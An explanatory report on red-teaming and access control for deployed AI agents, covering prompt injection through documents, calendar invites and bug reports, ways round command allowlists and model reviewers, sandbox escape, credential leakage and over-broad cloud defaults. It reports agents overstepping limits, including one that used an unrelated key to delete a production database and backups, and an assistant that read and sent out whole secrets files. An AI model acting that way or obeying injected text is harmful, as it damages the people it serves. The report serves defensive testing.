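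NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and matching its permissions to those of the person asking. That person's permissions may cover far more than one task needs, though. Agents that ignored unauthorized users were "significantly harder to test". A user list does little for Marlow because its support agent has to answer every customer. It also doesn't stop an attacker who plants text in a document that an authorized employee asks the agent to read.

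### Tools that run arbitrary code

Many agents have a tool that runs whatever command the model writes. Developers like it because it can replace dozens of narrower tools. But anyone who can influence the model's output may be able to use it to run programs in the runtime. NVIDIA considers this the highest-impact risk for agents that an attacker can reach.

A command that looks harmless can be dangerous. Installing a software package can run code written by the package's author, and running a project's tests executes whatever the test files contain. Coding agents do both routinely, so a second model that reviews commands tends to approve them. An agent without a command tool may still be able to run code if it can write files, because some configuration files contain commands that another program later executes.

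Some developers try to solve this with a list of permitted commands. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, describe how such a list failed in one of two tests that their team at IBM Research carried out on proprietary agents in 2025. The agent diagnosed bugs that users had reported on GitHub. It could run only approved commands, and its developers had also banned some of those commands' options. But two of the approved commands had little-known features that start other programs, and the testers used those features to run their own code.

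The other product was a platform customers use to build agents. Its model identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging interface that executed users' code without involving the model, so a refusal by the model would not have stopped that code from running.

Once an attacker can run arbitrary code, the limits in a connector offer little protection, and the sandbox has to contain the damage. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, explains why the operating system should enforce the sandbox's restrictions. The software around the model can inspect a command before starting it but has no control over programs that the command then starts, whereas operating-system restrictions cover every process in the sandbox.

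To test this, the tester has the agent run a harmless script that tries to create a file outside its workspace and change one of the agent's configuration files. The operating system should block both attempts. The tester then repeats them through every tool that can write files, since many products sandbox only the command tool.

### What changed when egress was restricted

Besides sending data out, code in a runtime with open egress can connect to the attacker's computer. The attacker can then type commands over that connection without needing the model to run them. Eykholt and colleagues opened such a connection from the GitHub assistant's container and reached cloud storage that held copies of other repositories registered with the assistant. The company's monitoring did not flag the activity, because it came from a trusted internal service. The agent-building platform's container had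 no outbound restrictions.

Open egress is a failure of the network boundary, and connection attempts from inside the runtime reveal it, as they did at Marlow. NVIDIA adds that the restrictions should apply at every network boundary the agent touches and that the agent must have no access to them, so the tester should also try to change them from inside the runtime.

Where a company had restricted egress to what the task required, NVIDIA's testers had to do everything through the agent. They had to keep the model cooperative, get its answers past output filters, and manipulate or restart the session when the model began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their results less reliable, though NVIDIA doesn't say by how much. A slower attack with more messages also gives the company more opportunity to notice it.

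Even when the restrictions blocked a direct connection, the testers could often get the agent to write out credentials in the chat.

### Secrets readable in the runtime

Developers commonly supply credentials to a program as environment variables, which are settings held in memory, to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA considers this reasonable when only the company's own code runs in the container, but an agent that can run commands there can print the variables. The team also found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories, as well as OAuth refresh tokens. A refresh token is particularly useful to an attacker because its holder can exchange it for new access tokens after the old ones expire.

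Egress rules cannot stop an agent from including such secrets in its replies. Attackers may then be able to use a leaked credential from their own computers, as with Marlow's storage key, so network control cannot replace credential control.

Microsoft (2026) found the same weakness in Claude Code GitHub Action, Anthropic's software for running an agent in automated GitHub jobs, where it may have to read bug reports from strangers. Anthropic had provided a sandbox for the command tool and removed secrets from its environment, but the file-reading tool ran outside that protection and could read the key to Anthropic's model service. The key could then leak through a public comment or a log, depending on how a project had set up the job. GitHub's scanner, which blanks out known types of credentials, missed the key because the model had altered the text first. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29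 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May.

NVIDIA's own software had a similar problem. NIST's *CVE-2026-24222 Detail* describes a flaw in NeMoClaw's sandbox setup, which did not properly restrict access to the host machine's environment variables. A prompt injection could make an agent read those variables and send them out. Tenable's *CVE-2026-24222* (2026) dates the entry to 28 April and rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10.

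A tester can check whether an agent can read secrets by placing a decoy credential wherever the runtime keeps real ones, then trying to read it through each of the agent's tools. The tester also searches the agent's replies, comments and logs for the decoy. As the GitHub case shows, the search has to cover fragments and altered versions.

NVIDIA recommends keeping lasting secrets out of the agent's reach and issuing a short-lived token with a narrow scope when a task needs one. *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* adds a credential proxy, a separate program that handles the real keys so that the agent never receives them. An attacker who hijacks the agent therefore cannot copy a key and keep using it after the company shuts the agent down. The attacker can still misuse any access the proxy provides, so the permissions behind each key have to be narrow too.

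NVIDIA's January guidance on coding agents made egress controls mandatory but only recommended keeping secrets from the agent, while warning that exposed secrets remained a risk even behind network controls. The July findings are a good reason to treat both as mandatory, at least for agents that strangers can influence.

### Why NVIDIA ranks controls outside the model first

The most common protection NVIDIA's team found was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behavior. Some companies had added a second model to judge inputs or outputs. The testers got past such defenses with three approaches, each of which worked on multiple systems. They presented harmful requests as legitimate work, escalated in small steps, and chose routine tasks with harmful side effects.

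Both defenses depend on a language model's judgment, so they are as unreliable as the model's own refusals. NVIDIA therefore puts controls outside the model first. Its recommendations, in rough order of importance, are:

1. Allow only specific, authenticated users to interact with the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that the agent cannot reconfigure.
3. Block all egress except to the destinations the task requires.
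4. Keep secrets out of the runtime's files and environment.
5. Install packages only from validated repositories.
6. Give the agent only the tools its job requires.
7. Limit persistent storage, and never let the agent write to a place from which programs later run.
8. Use recent models, particularly as reviewers.

NVIDIA puts newer models last, but concedes that they are harder to manipulate. It says an attacker with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them. Results from a red-teaming competition also suggest the choice of model matters. NIST reports that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

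Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* shows that a capable model can make attacks much harder. Testers at Block, a payments company, hid instructions in calendar invitations, hoping that employees would ask the company's agent, goose, about their day. Because the models had improved, the testers had to write long injections. They sent about 50 invitations a day for roughly five days without success. Employees were using many different models, and an update to the calendar connector made the agent miss the invitations. A second campaign failed because of a typo in the injection.

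In the third campaign, the testers contacted goose's developers about an invented bug, and one developer ran a poisoned workflow. The attack compromised an employee's laptop, but Block's security staff quickly detected and contained it. Most of the earlier obstacles were accidental, so a company cannot count on them. Block advises companies never to rely on the AI for access control.

### How far other tests support the findings

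NVIDIA does not state how many agents it assessed, who operated them or how often each failure occurred, so "most common" could mean three agents out of five or thirty out of fifty. The list describes agents that the team managed to exploit and doesn't show how many it could not exploit. NVIDIA also published no data that outsiders could use to check the results.

The two IBM tests support much of the pattern. Eykholt and colleagues ran arbitrary code on both products, found open egress and got further into internal systems than either product should have allowed. In the agent-building platform's containers, they found certificates and internal service addresses but do not report working passwords there, so the support for NVIDIA's finding on secrets is weaker. They also had the GitHub assistant's source code, which they say sped up the work but was not necessary.

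The GitHub test also raises doubts about putting user access first. An attacker needed only permission to report a bug, and an authorized repository owner then started the agent. The testers could hide instructions in a bug report so that the agent received them but the owner couldn't see them on the page. This weakens the developers' argument that an owner who starts the agent consents to everything it does.

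*Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports on twelve months of tests by a third team, Microsoft's AI Red Team, also without counts. The failure the team exploited most consistently was the bypass of human approval, and it gained access most reliably by injection through outside content. Its emphasis differs from NVIDIA's, possibly because the two teams tested different systems, since someone who can chat with an agent has less need to plant text in a document. The finding about approval is awkward for NVIDIA's design for company agents, which requires human approval for every action that changes a system.

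NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in its advice, because the sandboxes it recommends include its own product, OpenShell, alongside Docker and virtual machines. On 25 August, less than four weeks after the red team's post, two serious flaws in OpenShell for Linux became public. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes one that lets an attacker escape the sandbox and rates it 9.9 out of 10. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), this flaw affects versions up to 0.0.33. The other, which CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-65092* (2026) rates 8.5, lets an attacker bypass part of the network policy. A company that installs a sandbox has to keep it up to date and run negative tests from inside it, but neither flaw justifies going back to written instructions.

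## Which permissions agents accumulate in companies

An agent in a secure sandbox still has whatever access its credentials give it to the company's mail, databases and cloud accounts. NVIDIA's team gave no figures on how broad that access was. Surveys and scans from 2025 and 2026 cover many more companies and connectors, but in less depth than a red team can.

### What agents can typically reach

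In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 228 IT and security professionals about agents at their organizations. According to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), 56% said agents worked with internal applications or programming interfaces, 49% with online business software, 44% with cloud infrastructure, 37% with data platforms and 35% with development pipelines, which automatically test and release code.

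How much an agent can do in such a system depends on the permission behind the connection. Some common permissions are much wider than the job:

- An office assistant that summarizes meetings can read its user's whole mailbox and shared drives, and send messages in the user's name.
- A coding agent that fixes bugs in one project can write to every repository its owner can change.
- An agent that answers questions about sales logs in to the database as an administrator, who can also alter and delete tables.
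- An agent that looks for the cause of an outage holds a cloud role that lets it create and delete servers.

A narrower permission is not always available. Mail services, for example, usually let a user grant access to a whole mailbox, but not to only the messages about one project.

### How the access builds up

Companies rarely grant an agent all of its permissions in one decision. The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it use the account of the employee who starts it, and 31% of the organizations in the Cloud Security Alliance's survey allowed this. The agent can then search everything the account can open, including files from departments the employee left years ago.

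Employees can also grant access with a single click. When an employee connects an assistant to her mail, the mail service shows an OAuth consent screen that lists the access the assistant requests. The list often covers every feature of the product, so someone who only wants summaries also agrees to let the assistant send mail. The grant usually lasts until somebody revokes it, and the IT department may not know about it. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports a survey by Delinea, a company that sells access-control software, in which 34% of IT leaders said that a business team without oversight, or an employee without formal approval, had made the most recent grant of access to an AI tool.

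Service accounts, which companies create for programs instead of people, accumulate permissions when several agents share one. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 43% of organizations had agents that used a shared or generic service account. For example, if a reporting agent that needs to read the sales database shares an account with a cleanup agent that needs to delete old records from it, the reporting agent can delete records too. Any permission added later for another agent also goes to every agent on the account.

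An agent also gains tools after its launch. It might start with a calendar, then get file search and later a messaging tool. Each addition may be reasonable, but an agent that can both search files and send messages can also leak files. Removing a tool later does not necessarily cancel its credential. MCP makes additions easy. The security company Cequence, which commissioned a survey from the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), reports that 14% of organizations let agents connect to outside tools and data through MCP without restriction. Most of the others had a list of approved connections, but only 49% of the organizations with a list had a team that regularly maintained and audited it. Cloud platforms may also give a new agent a broad role by default.

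Much of this access would end automatically if credentials expired, but the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organization, reports that 92% of organizations fail to replace the credentials of programs and agents every 90 days. Credentials can even outlast the need for the agent. The EMA survey found that companies had paused or dropped 31% of their agent pilots, and Cequence says that many of those agents had real credentials that nobody removed. In October, Delinea (2026) reported that in some finance departments, agents kept running after the person who deployed them had left.

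Finally, an agent can pick up credentials from the files it reads, as Marlow's agent could have done with the forgotten storage key.

### Three surveys of company practice

1Password, which sells password managers and is building a product that issues credentials to agents, surveyed 1,000 full-time employees of US firms with at least 250 staff between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half in development or engineering. Atwell (2026) reports in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance* that 71% said agents had access to sensitive data such as customer information, intellectual property and personnel records. An agent like Marlow's needs to read customer data to answer customers, so the 71% figure does not show how many respondents had agents with too much access. Giving agents persistent access, which nobody revokes when the task is done,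 is closer to a breach of least privilege, and 40% of the developers did this.

Developers might give agents credentials that never expire to avoid outages. One respondent, a network administrator at a mid-sized company, described a major outage that began when an agent's credential expired without anyone noticing. A permanent credential prevents that kind of outage but leaves the access open to an attacker.

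Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders and, separately, 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organizations that used AI and had at least 500 employees. Among the leaders, 42% said their organization had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. Some organizations revoked access on a schedule or waited for an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tool. In about half of cases, Clubic reports, the agent worked with the rights of the person who had started it.

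Some organizations in the Delinea survey could revoke a credential immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session, a gap like the one in Marlow's database. In a separate survey of more than 2,000 IT decision-makers, Delinea (2026) reported in March that 59% of organizations lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for agents and other programs.

For Cequence, EMA surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. While 48.5% felt very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% provisioned agents with least privilege, according to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*. Those shares are about 98 and 66 respondents, so at least about 32 were very confident without following the practice that would justify their confidence.

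Cequence's headline gives a wider gap, 94% against 33%, because it includes respondents who were only somewhat confident. Many of them may not have had the information to judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that 47% of the respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.

### What vendor surveys can and cannot show

1Password, Delinea and Cequence all sell products for the problems their surveys describe. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the Alliance's survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. A sponsor has reason to ask about gaps that its product fills and to put the most alarming figure in the headline, though sponsorship does not make the answers false.

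People can report reliably on what they do themselves. A developer knows whether she usually revokes an agent's access after a task, and she has little reason to invent a bad habit, so the 40% in 1Password's survey is more likely to be too low than too high. A manager who says the company provisions agents with least privilege is usually describing a policy, and none of the surveys compared such answers with the permission settings. Marlow's developers didn't mention the forgotten storage key to the tester, and they would have left it out of a questionnaire too.

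The answers also depend heavily on the wording. ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents* reports that in the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 57% had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately scoped, yet 74% said that agents often receive more access than necessary. At least 31% therefore gave both answers, perhaps because they were thinking of their own agents in one case and of agents in general in the other.

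The surveys also differ on shared accounts. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure was 43%, while only 3% of EMA's respondents said their agents shared or inherited credentials. The Alliance let respondents name several arrangements, but EMA seems to have put each organization in a single category. One category, with 32.2% of organizations, was for those that required unique identities but didn't consistently enforce them, and some of these presumably had shared accounts too.

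Estimates of how many organizations have had agents exceed their limits vary just as widely. The figure is 53% in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% in EMA's and 87% in Delinea's. Delinea's figure includes suspected cases. Clubic reports that about three quarters of the 87% had confirmed theirs, which would be roughly 65% of all organizations surveyed. That probably matches EMA's figure by coincidence, because EMA asked about any action outside an agent's intended scope, while Delinea asked only about access to sensitive data in the past year.

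Even a random sample of 202 respondents would have a margin of error of almost seven percentage points, and these surveys did not sample companies at random. They are good evidence that leaving access in place is common, but a tester cannot learn from them how many permissions a typical agent holds or what share of them is excess, as one could from the comparison at Marlow.

### Measurements of MCP connectors

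Researchers have also examined connectors directly, which avoids the problem of what respondents know or admit. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, downloaded the source code of 2,562 MCP connectors from one online marketplace. Their software searched the code for calls to functions that use sensitive resources, without running any of it. They counted the connectors with at least one such call:

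| Resource | Connectors | Share of 2,562 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Network, such as opening a connection | 1,438 | 56% |
| System, such as starting another program | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files, such as reading or writing | 613 | 24% |
| Memory, such as loading outside code into the program | 25 | 1% |

Unlike a phone app, which needs permission to use the camera or contact list, an MCP connector on an employee's computer generally doesn't have to request access. It runs with the employee's own rights, so a connector for publishing blog posts can open any file the employee can. Li and colleagues examined one such connector, which could start other programs and copy files without restriction. The counts therefore show what the connectors' code uses, but a hijacked connector could usually reach more, because nothing confines it to the functions its author chose.

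The counts also do not measure whether connectors have more access than they need, since a connector for an online service has to use the network and one that runs a project's tests has to start programs. The true numbers may be higher, because the software skipped third-party libraries, through which many connectors probably contact their services. Many of the connectors may have few users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 8,401 projects from six marketplaces, classifies more than half as abandoned or of little value.

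Other researchers have checked whether connectors that run as servers on the internet require a login, but their results differ so much that a single figure would be misleading. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) reports that, of 7,973 servers, 40.55% required no credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29% used a fixed token or key. *Exposed by Design* (2026) used addresses gathered from eleven public sources in July 2026 and confirmed 640 working servers. Of the 414 that were sent test requests, 91.8% had no OAuth. Across all 640, the study also counted 687 tools that could run operating-system commands without any access control.

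The newest of these studies, *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), suggests the opposite. It covers 179 addresses from two public registries, and 94.6% of the servers on commercial hosting platforms enforced OAuth. The platform checks the login before a request reaches the connector, so the connector's developer does not have to build the check. Its automated tests could not examine 82.9% of the reachable servers, mainly because those servers required a login. Studies that test servers from outside may therefore reveal most about the least protected ones. None of these studies covers connectors inside company networks, which outsiders cannot find.

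A login controls who can use a connector, but not what the connector can do. A server that implements OAuth correctly may still pass every request to a database under an administrator's account. Where the company stores a fixed key also matters. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) describes connectors whose developers had written keys directly into the code or configuration, including a spreadsheet connector with a working key for Google's Gemini models.

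The largest recent count of stored credentials comes from the settings of a coding agent. When a developer approves a command in Anthropic's Claude Code by choosing "Yes, and don't ask again", the software saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a file in the project folder. The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for public copies of this file and found 104,185 of them in 103,617 repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*. The files contained 2,539 secrets across 1,994 of those repositories, or about 2%. Most belonged to individual developers, but Apiiro also counted 63 organizations. The secrets included the password to a production database and a database vendor's administrator key for its cloud account.

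These developers meant only to approve a command, but they also stored the credential in it. Apiiro could count only the files that had become public, but an access assessment has to include private copies, because an agent working in the folder may be able to read them. Common secret scanners often miss these passwords because they look for the typical format of a key, and a password inside a command can look like any other word.

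### The NordLayer case

A single file can give an agent access to several company systems. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* describes an incident that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product, AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions told the assistant to take an access token for GitLab, a service that hosts code, from a settings file. The same file held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

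The assistant needed only one line of the file but read all of it in ten sessions over three weeks. Each time, it sent the contents to the outside company that ran the model. An egress rule would not have stopped this, because the assistant cannot work without sending text to its model. In a fresh copy of the project, the settings file was missing, so the assistant printed all of the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the leak and advised replacing the credentials.

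The assistant was doing what the engineer had asked, and nobody had attacked it. A list of its permissions would have shown access to GitLab, but the personnel system would not have listed it as a user, because the token in the file belonged to another account. A tester could have exported the permission settings of every system in the company without finding the assistant's access to the personnel system, which existed only because someone had put several credentials in one file.

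This account comes from a vendor whose product found the problem, and the vendor does not report that anyone misused the passwords. In a separate incident in April 2026, according to Clubic, a coding agent at a company called PocketOS ran into a credential error in a test environment, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and the backups in nine seconds.

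In NordLayer's second case, the employee helped the assistant get around the company's MCP connector, which did not let it open pages in Confluence, an internal documentation system. The employee asked whether a new access token would work, and it did. A negative test of the connector would still have passed, because the connector still did not open the pages. The gap was in Confluence, which let an employee create a token for the same pages without checking what would use it.

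To fix the settings file, the company has to give the assistant a separate GitLab token that covers only the project under review and move the other credentials to a vault the assistant cannot open. It also has to replace every password the assistant has read, since copies may remain in session records.

### What the tester has to list

A list of the agent's roles and tools would miss much of this access. For each route, the tester also needs to record where the access came from and what would end it.

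| Source of access | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| The person who starts the agent | Everything that person's account can open, checked for a long-serving employee as well as a new one |
| Consent at installation | Each grant in the mail, file and code services, with its scope, its date and the person who gave it |
| Service accounts | Every agent and program that uses the account, and which of them needs each permission |
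| Tools and connectors | The account each connector runs under, how it checks who is calling, and any credentials left from tools the company has removed |
| Tokens and keys | The owner, the expiry date and the last replacement, including those from abandoned pilots |
| Files, environment variables and saved approvals | Every secret the agent can read, and the system and account it belongs to |

The tester has to search the files from inside the runtime, under the agent's own account, because a search under an administrator's account would also turn up secrets that the agent cannot read. The search should cover settings files, saved commands and session records, and the tester should read the saved commands instead of relying on a scanner.

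When the tester finds a secret, they ask the owner of the system it opens what the account behind it is allowed to do, and add those permissions to the agent's total. The tester does not log in with the secret, because the system may be a production system outside the agreed scope. At the company in the NordLayer case, the tester would have had to ask the owners of the personnel system and the business intelligence service, who had no reason to think that a code-review assistant could use their systems.

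## Default permissions on Google Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

An agent on a cloud platform can have too much access from its first day, because the platform supplies its identity and default permissions. In 2026, security researchers examined these defaults on two platforms for building and hosting agents, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore.

### How a deployed agent gets its identity

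When a developer uploads an agent, the platform runs it under an identity. On Google Cloud, this is usually a service account. The account is granted roles, which are sets of permissions that commonly apply to a whole project, the unit in which a customer groups its cloud resources. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role is itself an identity, with a policy that lists what it may do. According to AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*, AgentCore assumes such a role to run each agent, and the role needs a trust policy that permits this.

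The agent's code still has to prove its identity to other services. On Google Cloud, it does so with a temporary token from the metadata service, which programs can reach only from inside the runtime, at a fixed internal address. If the agent needs a file from cloud storage, the sequence is:

1. A software library in the agent's code asks the metadata service for a token.
2. The metadata service returns one for the identity attached to the runtime. It requires no password, because only code inside the runtime can reach it.
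3. The library sends the token to the storage service with its request.
4. The storage service checks the token and the identity's permissions, then returns the file or refuses.

The token soon expires and the library fetches another, so developers don't have to keep a permanent key in a file, where it might leak. But the metadata service cannot distinguish the library from other code in the runtime. If an attacker gets the agent to run a script, the script can get the same token.

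Blocking the metadata service entirely may stop the agent from working, and ordinary software uses it too. For example, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* includes a sample agent that gets a project number from the service. The token's permissions therefore have to be narrow enough that a stolen token does little harm.

### What Vertex AI's default identity could read

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the default permissions on Vertex AI did not follow least privilege. For *Double Agents*, the group built an agent with Google's development kit and deployed it on Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that hosts agents. One of the agent's tools requested a token from the metadata service and returned it to the researchers. The Hacker News reported the findings on 31 March 2026 in *Vertex AI Vulnerability Exposes Google Cloud Data and Private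 Artifacts*.

The token belonged to a service account that Google creates and manages. Google calls such an account a "service agent", a term unrelated to AI agents. Google Cloud's *Service agents* explains that Google automatically grants a service agent a role on the project when creating it. By default, all AI agents that a customer deployed on Agent Engine in one project shared the same account.

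With this token, Unit 42 could list every storage bucket (a container for files) in the customer's project and read every file in them. If Marlow Parts had hosted its support agent this way, the agent could have read the old customer exports in cloud storage without the forgotten key. In one heading, Unit 42 describes the result as becoming "Storage Admin", which overstates the access, since the storage permissions in the report allow only listing and reading.

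The token also gave access to Google's private repositories. The researchers downloaded core Agent Engine software images that an ordinary customer account could not access, and discovered others they had not known about. They could also read deployment files in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent. Those files named another restricted bucket, but the token did not give access to it. Google told Unit 42 that further controls prevent this account from altering production images, so an attacker could not have used it to plant code in other customers' agents.

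### Scopes and permissions

The token's scopes covered the Google Workspace apps Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the agent could not read anyone's mail.

A request succeeds only if the token's scope and the permissions of the identity behind the token both allow it, so a broad scope adds no access where the identity has no permission. By default, the service account had no Workspace permissions.

A token's scopes can also block actions that its service account has permission to take. In *Double Agent*, a report for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined Ray on Vertex AI, which spreads large computing jobs over many machines. Its service account had permission to create tokens for other service accounts, which could have given an attacker much wider access. But these requests failed because the scopes of the account's own token did not cover them.

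| Request | Token's scope | Identity's permission | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Engine: read a file in the customer's storage | Allows it | Allows it | Works |
| Agent Engine: read an employee's Gmail | Allows it | None by default | Refused |
| Ray: create a token for another service account | Does not allow it | Allows it | Refused |

A tester who checked only scopes would have wrongly reported access to Gmail, and one who checked only permissions would have wrongly reported control over other accounts.

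Unit 42 still criticizes the Workspace scopes because they were broad by default and customers could not edit them. Workspace was protected only because the agents' account lacked permissions, and an employee could grant one without realizing the consequences. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* tells customers to share a spreadsheet with one of the platform's service accounts if a database table draws on it. If an employee shared a confidential spreadsheet with the agents' account, the token's scope would not prevent any of those agents from reading it.

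### What a malicious test agent proves

Unit 42's researchers wrote the agent that handed over the token, so they did not have to take over someone else's agent or trick a model. Their experiment shows what any code in the runtime could do with the default identity, which is the information needed for an access assessment. It does not show how easily a prompt injection would work.

An injection would have the same effect only if the agent had a tool that runs code or sends requests the attacker chooses. This is realistic, because NVIDIA's red team found tools that run arbitrary code in many company agents. An agent that can only look up opening hours and reply to tickets would expose much less, even with the same identity, because the attacker could not reach the token.

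Attackers can also get code into the runtime without an injection. Unit 42 warns about ready-made agents that developers download and deploy. An insider could also change an agent the company already uses, as Shparaga and Hasson demonstrated on Agent Engine. Their test user needed permission to update an agent but not to read the company's storage. The user added a tool with hidden code to the agent. When somebody's question triggered the tool, the code gave the user control of the runtime, and with it the default service account. The user could then read the agents' chat sessions and memories as well as the storage buckets.

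They found a worse problem on Ray, where a user with the supposedly read-only "Vertex AI Viewer" role could click a link in Google's console and get a command line with full administrator rights on the cluster's main machine. From there, the user could obtain the service account's token, which allowed reading and writing in storage and in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

### How a wildcard connected AgentCore's agents

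On AgentCore, the problem was in the starter toolkit, a command-line program that deploys an agent. It creates the runtime, a memory store, a repository for the agent's software image, and a role. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit derives the role's name from the agent's name, so two agents with different names get different roles.

That meets the requirement for separate identities in NIST's tenets, but it did not isolate the agents from one another. Unit 42's *Cracks in the Bedrock* reports that each generated role covered resources throughout the AWS account. Ori Hadad published the report on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

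AWS policies use an asterisk as a wildcard, which stands for any name. Suppose a company has a public help agent and a personnel agent, each with its own memory store. In simplified form, the help agent's role would contain this rule:

```
Identity:   help-agent-role
Allow:      read memory, write memory
Resource:   memory/*
```

The developer probably meant to let the help agent use its own memory. But `memory/*` also matches `memory/personnel-agent`, so the help agent can read what employees have told the personnel agent. It can also add false entries, which the personnel agent may later rely on. Naming the store in the rule closes the gap:

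```
Resource:   memory/help-agent
```

To use the wildcard, an attacker has to know the other memory's identifier, which ends in random-looking characters. Unit 42 obtained it through another wildcard, which let the role download the software image of any agent in the account. The target's image contained a file with the identifier. With the identifier, an attacker could read or alter the target's conversation history. Unit 42 shows the downloaded image and the identifier, but no records from the other agent's memory. In June, Torkura (2026) published a practical demonstration of attacks between agents, *AgentCore or AgentSore*, for the security company Mitigant.

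Access to the images is a serious problem in itself, because they can contain source code and internal files, including those of programs unrelated to AI. Both rules have to name specific resources, because a company that removed only this access would still have the memory wildcard, and an attacker might find the identifier in a log or settings file instead.

### Borrowing a code interpreter's role

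A tool can also have more permissions than the agent that calls it. AgentCore's code interpreter runs code that an agent sends it. Each interpreter has its own role, and the toolkit's policy let every agent call every interpreter in the account.

Suppose the company's finance team has an interpreter that can read payroll files. The help agent's role does not allow it to open them. If an attacker hijacks the help agent, the following could happen:

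1. The help agent sends the finance interpreter a script that opens a payroll file.
2. The interpreter runs the script under its own role.
3. The storage service checks the interpreter's role and returns the file.
4. The interpreter passes the contents back to the help agent.

The interpreter has become a confused deputy. Unit 42 describes this as a risk but does not report carrying it out. The help agent's permission list would include permission to call interpreters but no entry for payroll. To find the agent's effective permissions, the tester has to look up the role of each interpreter the agent can call and add what that role allows.

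The policy also let any agent start any other agent. This route is less certain to work than using an interpreter, which has no model, because the other agent's model might refuse the request. A tester would still not count such a refusal as a control.

### What Google and AWS answered

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses and, according to Unit 42, advised customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions an agent needs. Some of this was already public. A 2025 Chinese version of Google Cloud's access control guide, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, mentions that the platform's service accounts may be able to read all storage and BigQuery data in a project. When Shparaga and Hasson reported their findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team.

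Unit 42 reported its findings to AWS on 17 November 2025, more than four months before publishing them. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the toolkit's default roles are for development and testing. It also told Unit 42 that these roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system".

### Vulnerability or configuration duty

AWS's answer is, in effect, that the customer must configure a proper role before real users depend on the agent. There is a good case for this. The access rules permitted exactly what the policy specified, so no component malfunctioned, and a customer can fix the problem without waiting for a patch. Broad default permissions also help developers who want to try a product briefly in an account with no real data.

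AWS chose the default values, and before the disclosure, its *Get started with the Amazon Bedrock AgentCore starter toolkit* told developers to accept them. A working prototype often becomes the production version, and the agent's behavior doesn't reveal that its role is too broad. In its commentary *there is no safe starter kit*, the consultancy AppSec Labs criticizes AWS for responding with only a change to its documentation.

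Customers also cannot be responsible for what they do not control. Only Google could restrict access to its own software images or change the scopes that customers could not edit. The viewer's ability to become an administrator on Ray comes closest to an ordinary vulnerability, because a role with that name and purpose should not allow administrative control. The storage permissions and AWS's wildcards are better described as unsafe defaults that customers could correct if they knew about them.

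In the Google support forum post *PERMISSION_DENIED*, a user named oumaima asked which account a deployed agent was using. A reply suggested granting the missing permission to the default account, which would give it to every agent that shared the account.

The label makes little difference to the assessment. The tester reports what the agent can reach, gives the platform's default as the cause, and rates the severity by the data in the project. The same default is harmless in an empty test project and serious in one that holds customer records. The researchers work for companies that sell security products, and none of them reports a real attack that used these defaults, but AWS has confirmed the central finding about its toolkit in a statement.

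### The defaults as they stand now

Google has renamed Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Agent Engine is now Agent Runtime. The shared service account is still the default, according to Google Cloud. Its permissions may have changed since Unit 42's test, so a tester has to look up the current list.

Google now recommends an alternative called agent identity, which it still marked as a preview in April 2026. Each agent gets its own identity, with project-wide permissions to write logs and call models, and access to only its own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Developers cannot create long-lived keys for this identity, according to Google Cloud's *agent identity*. Google's services also reject its tokens outside the intended runtime, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. This would have stopped researchers from using a stolen token on their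 own computer, but a script inside the runtime could still use it. The developer also has to select agent identity when creating the agent, because the default is the shared account.

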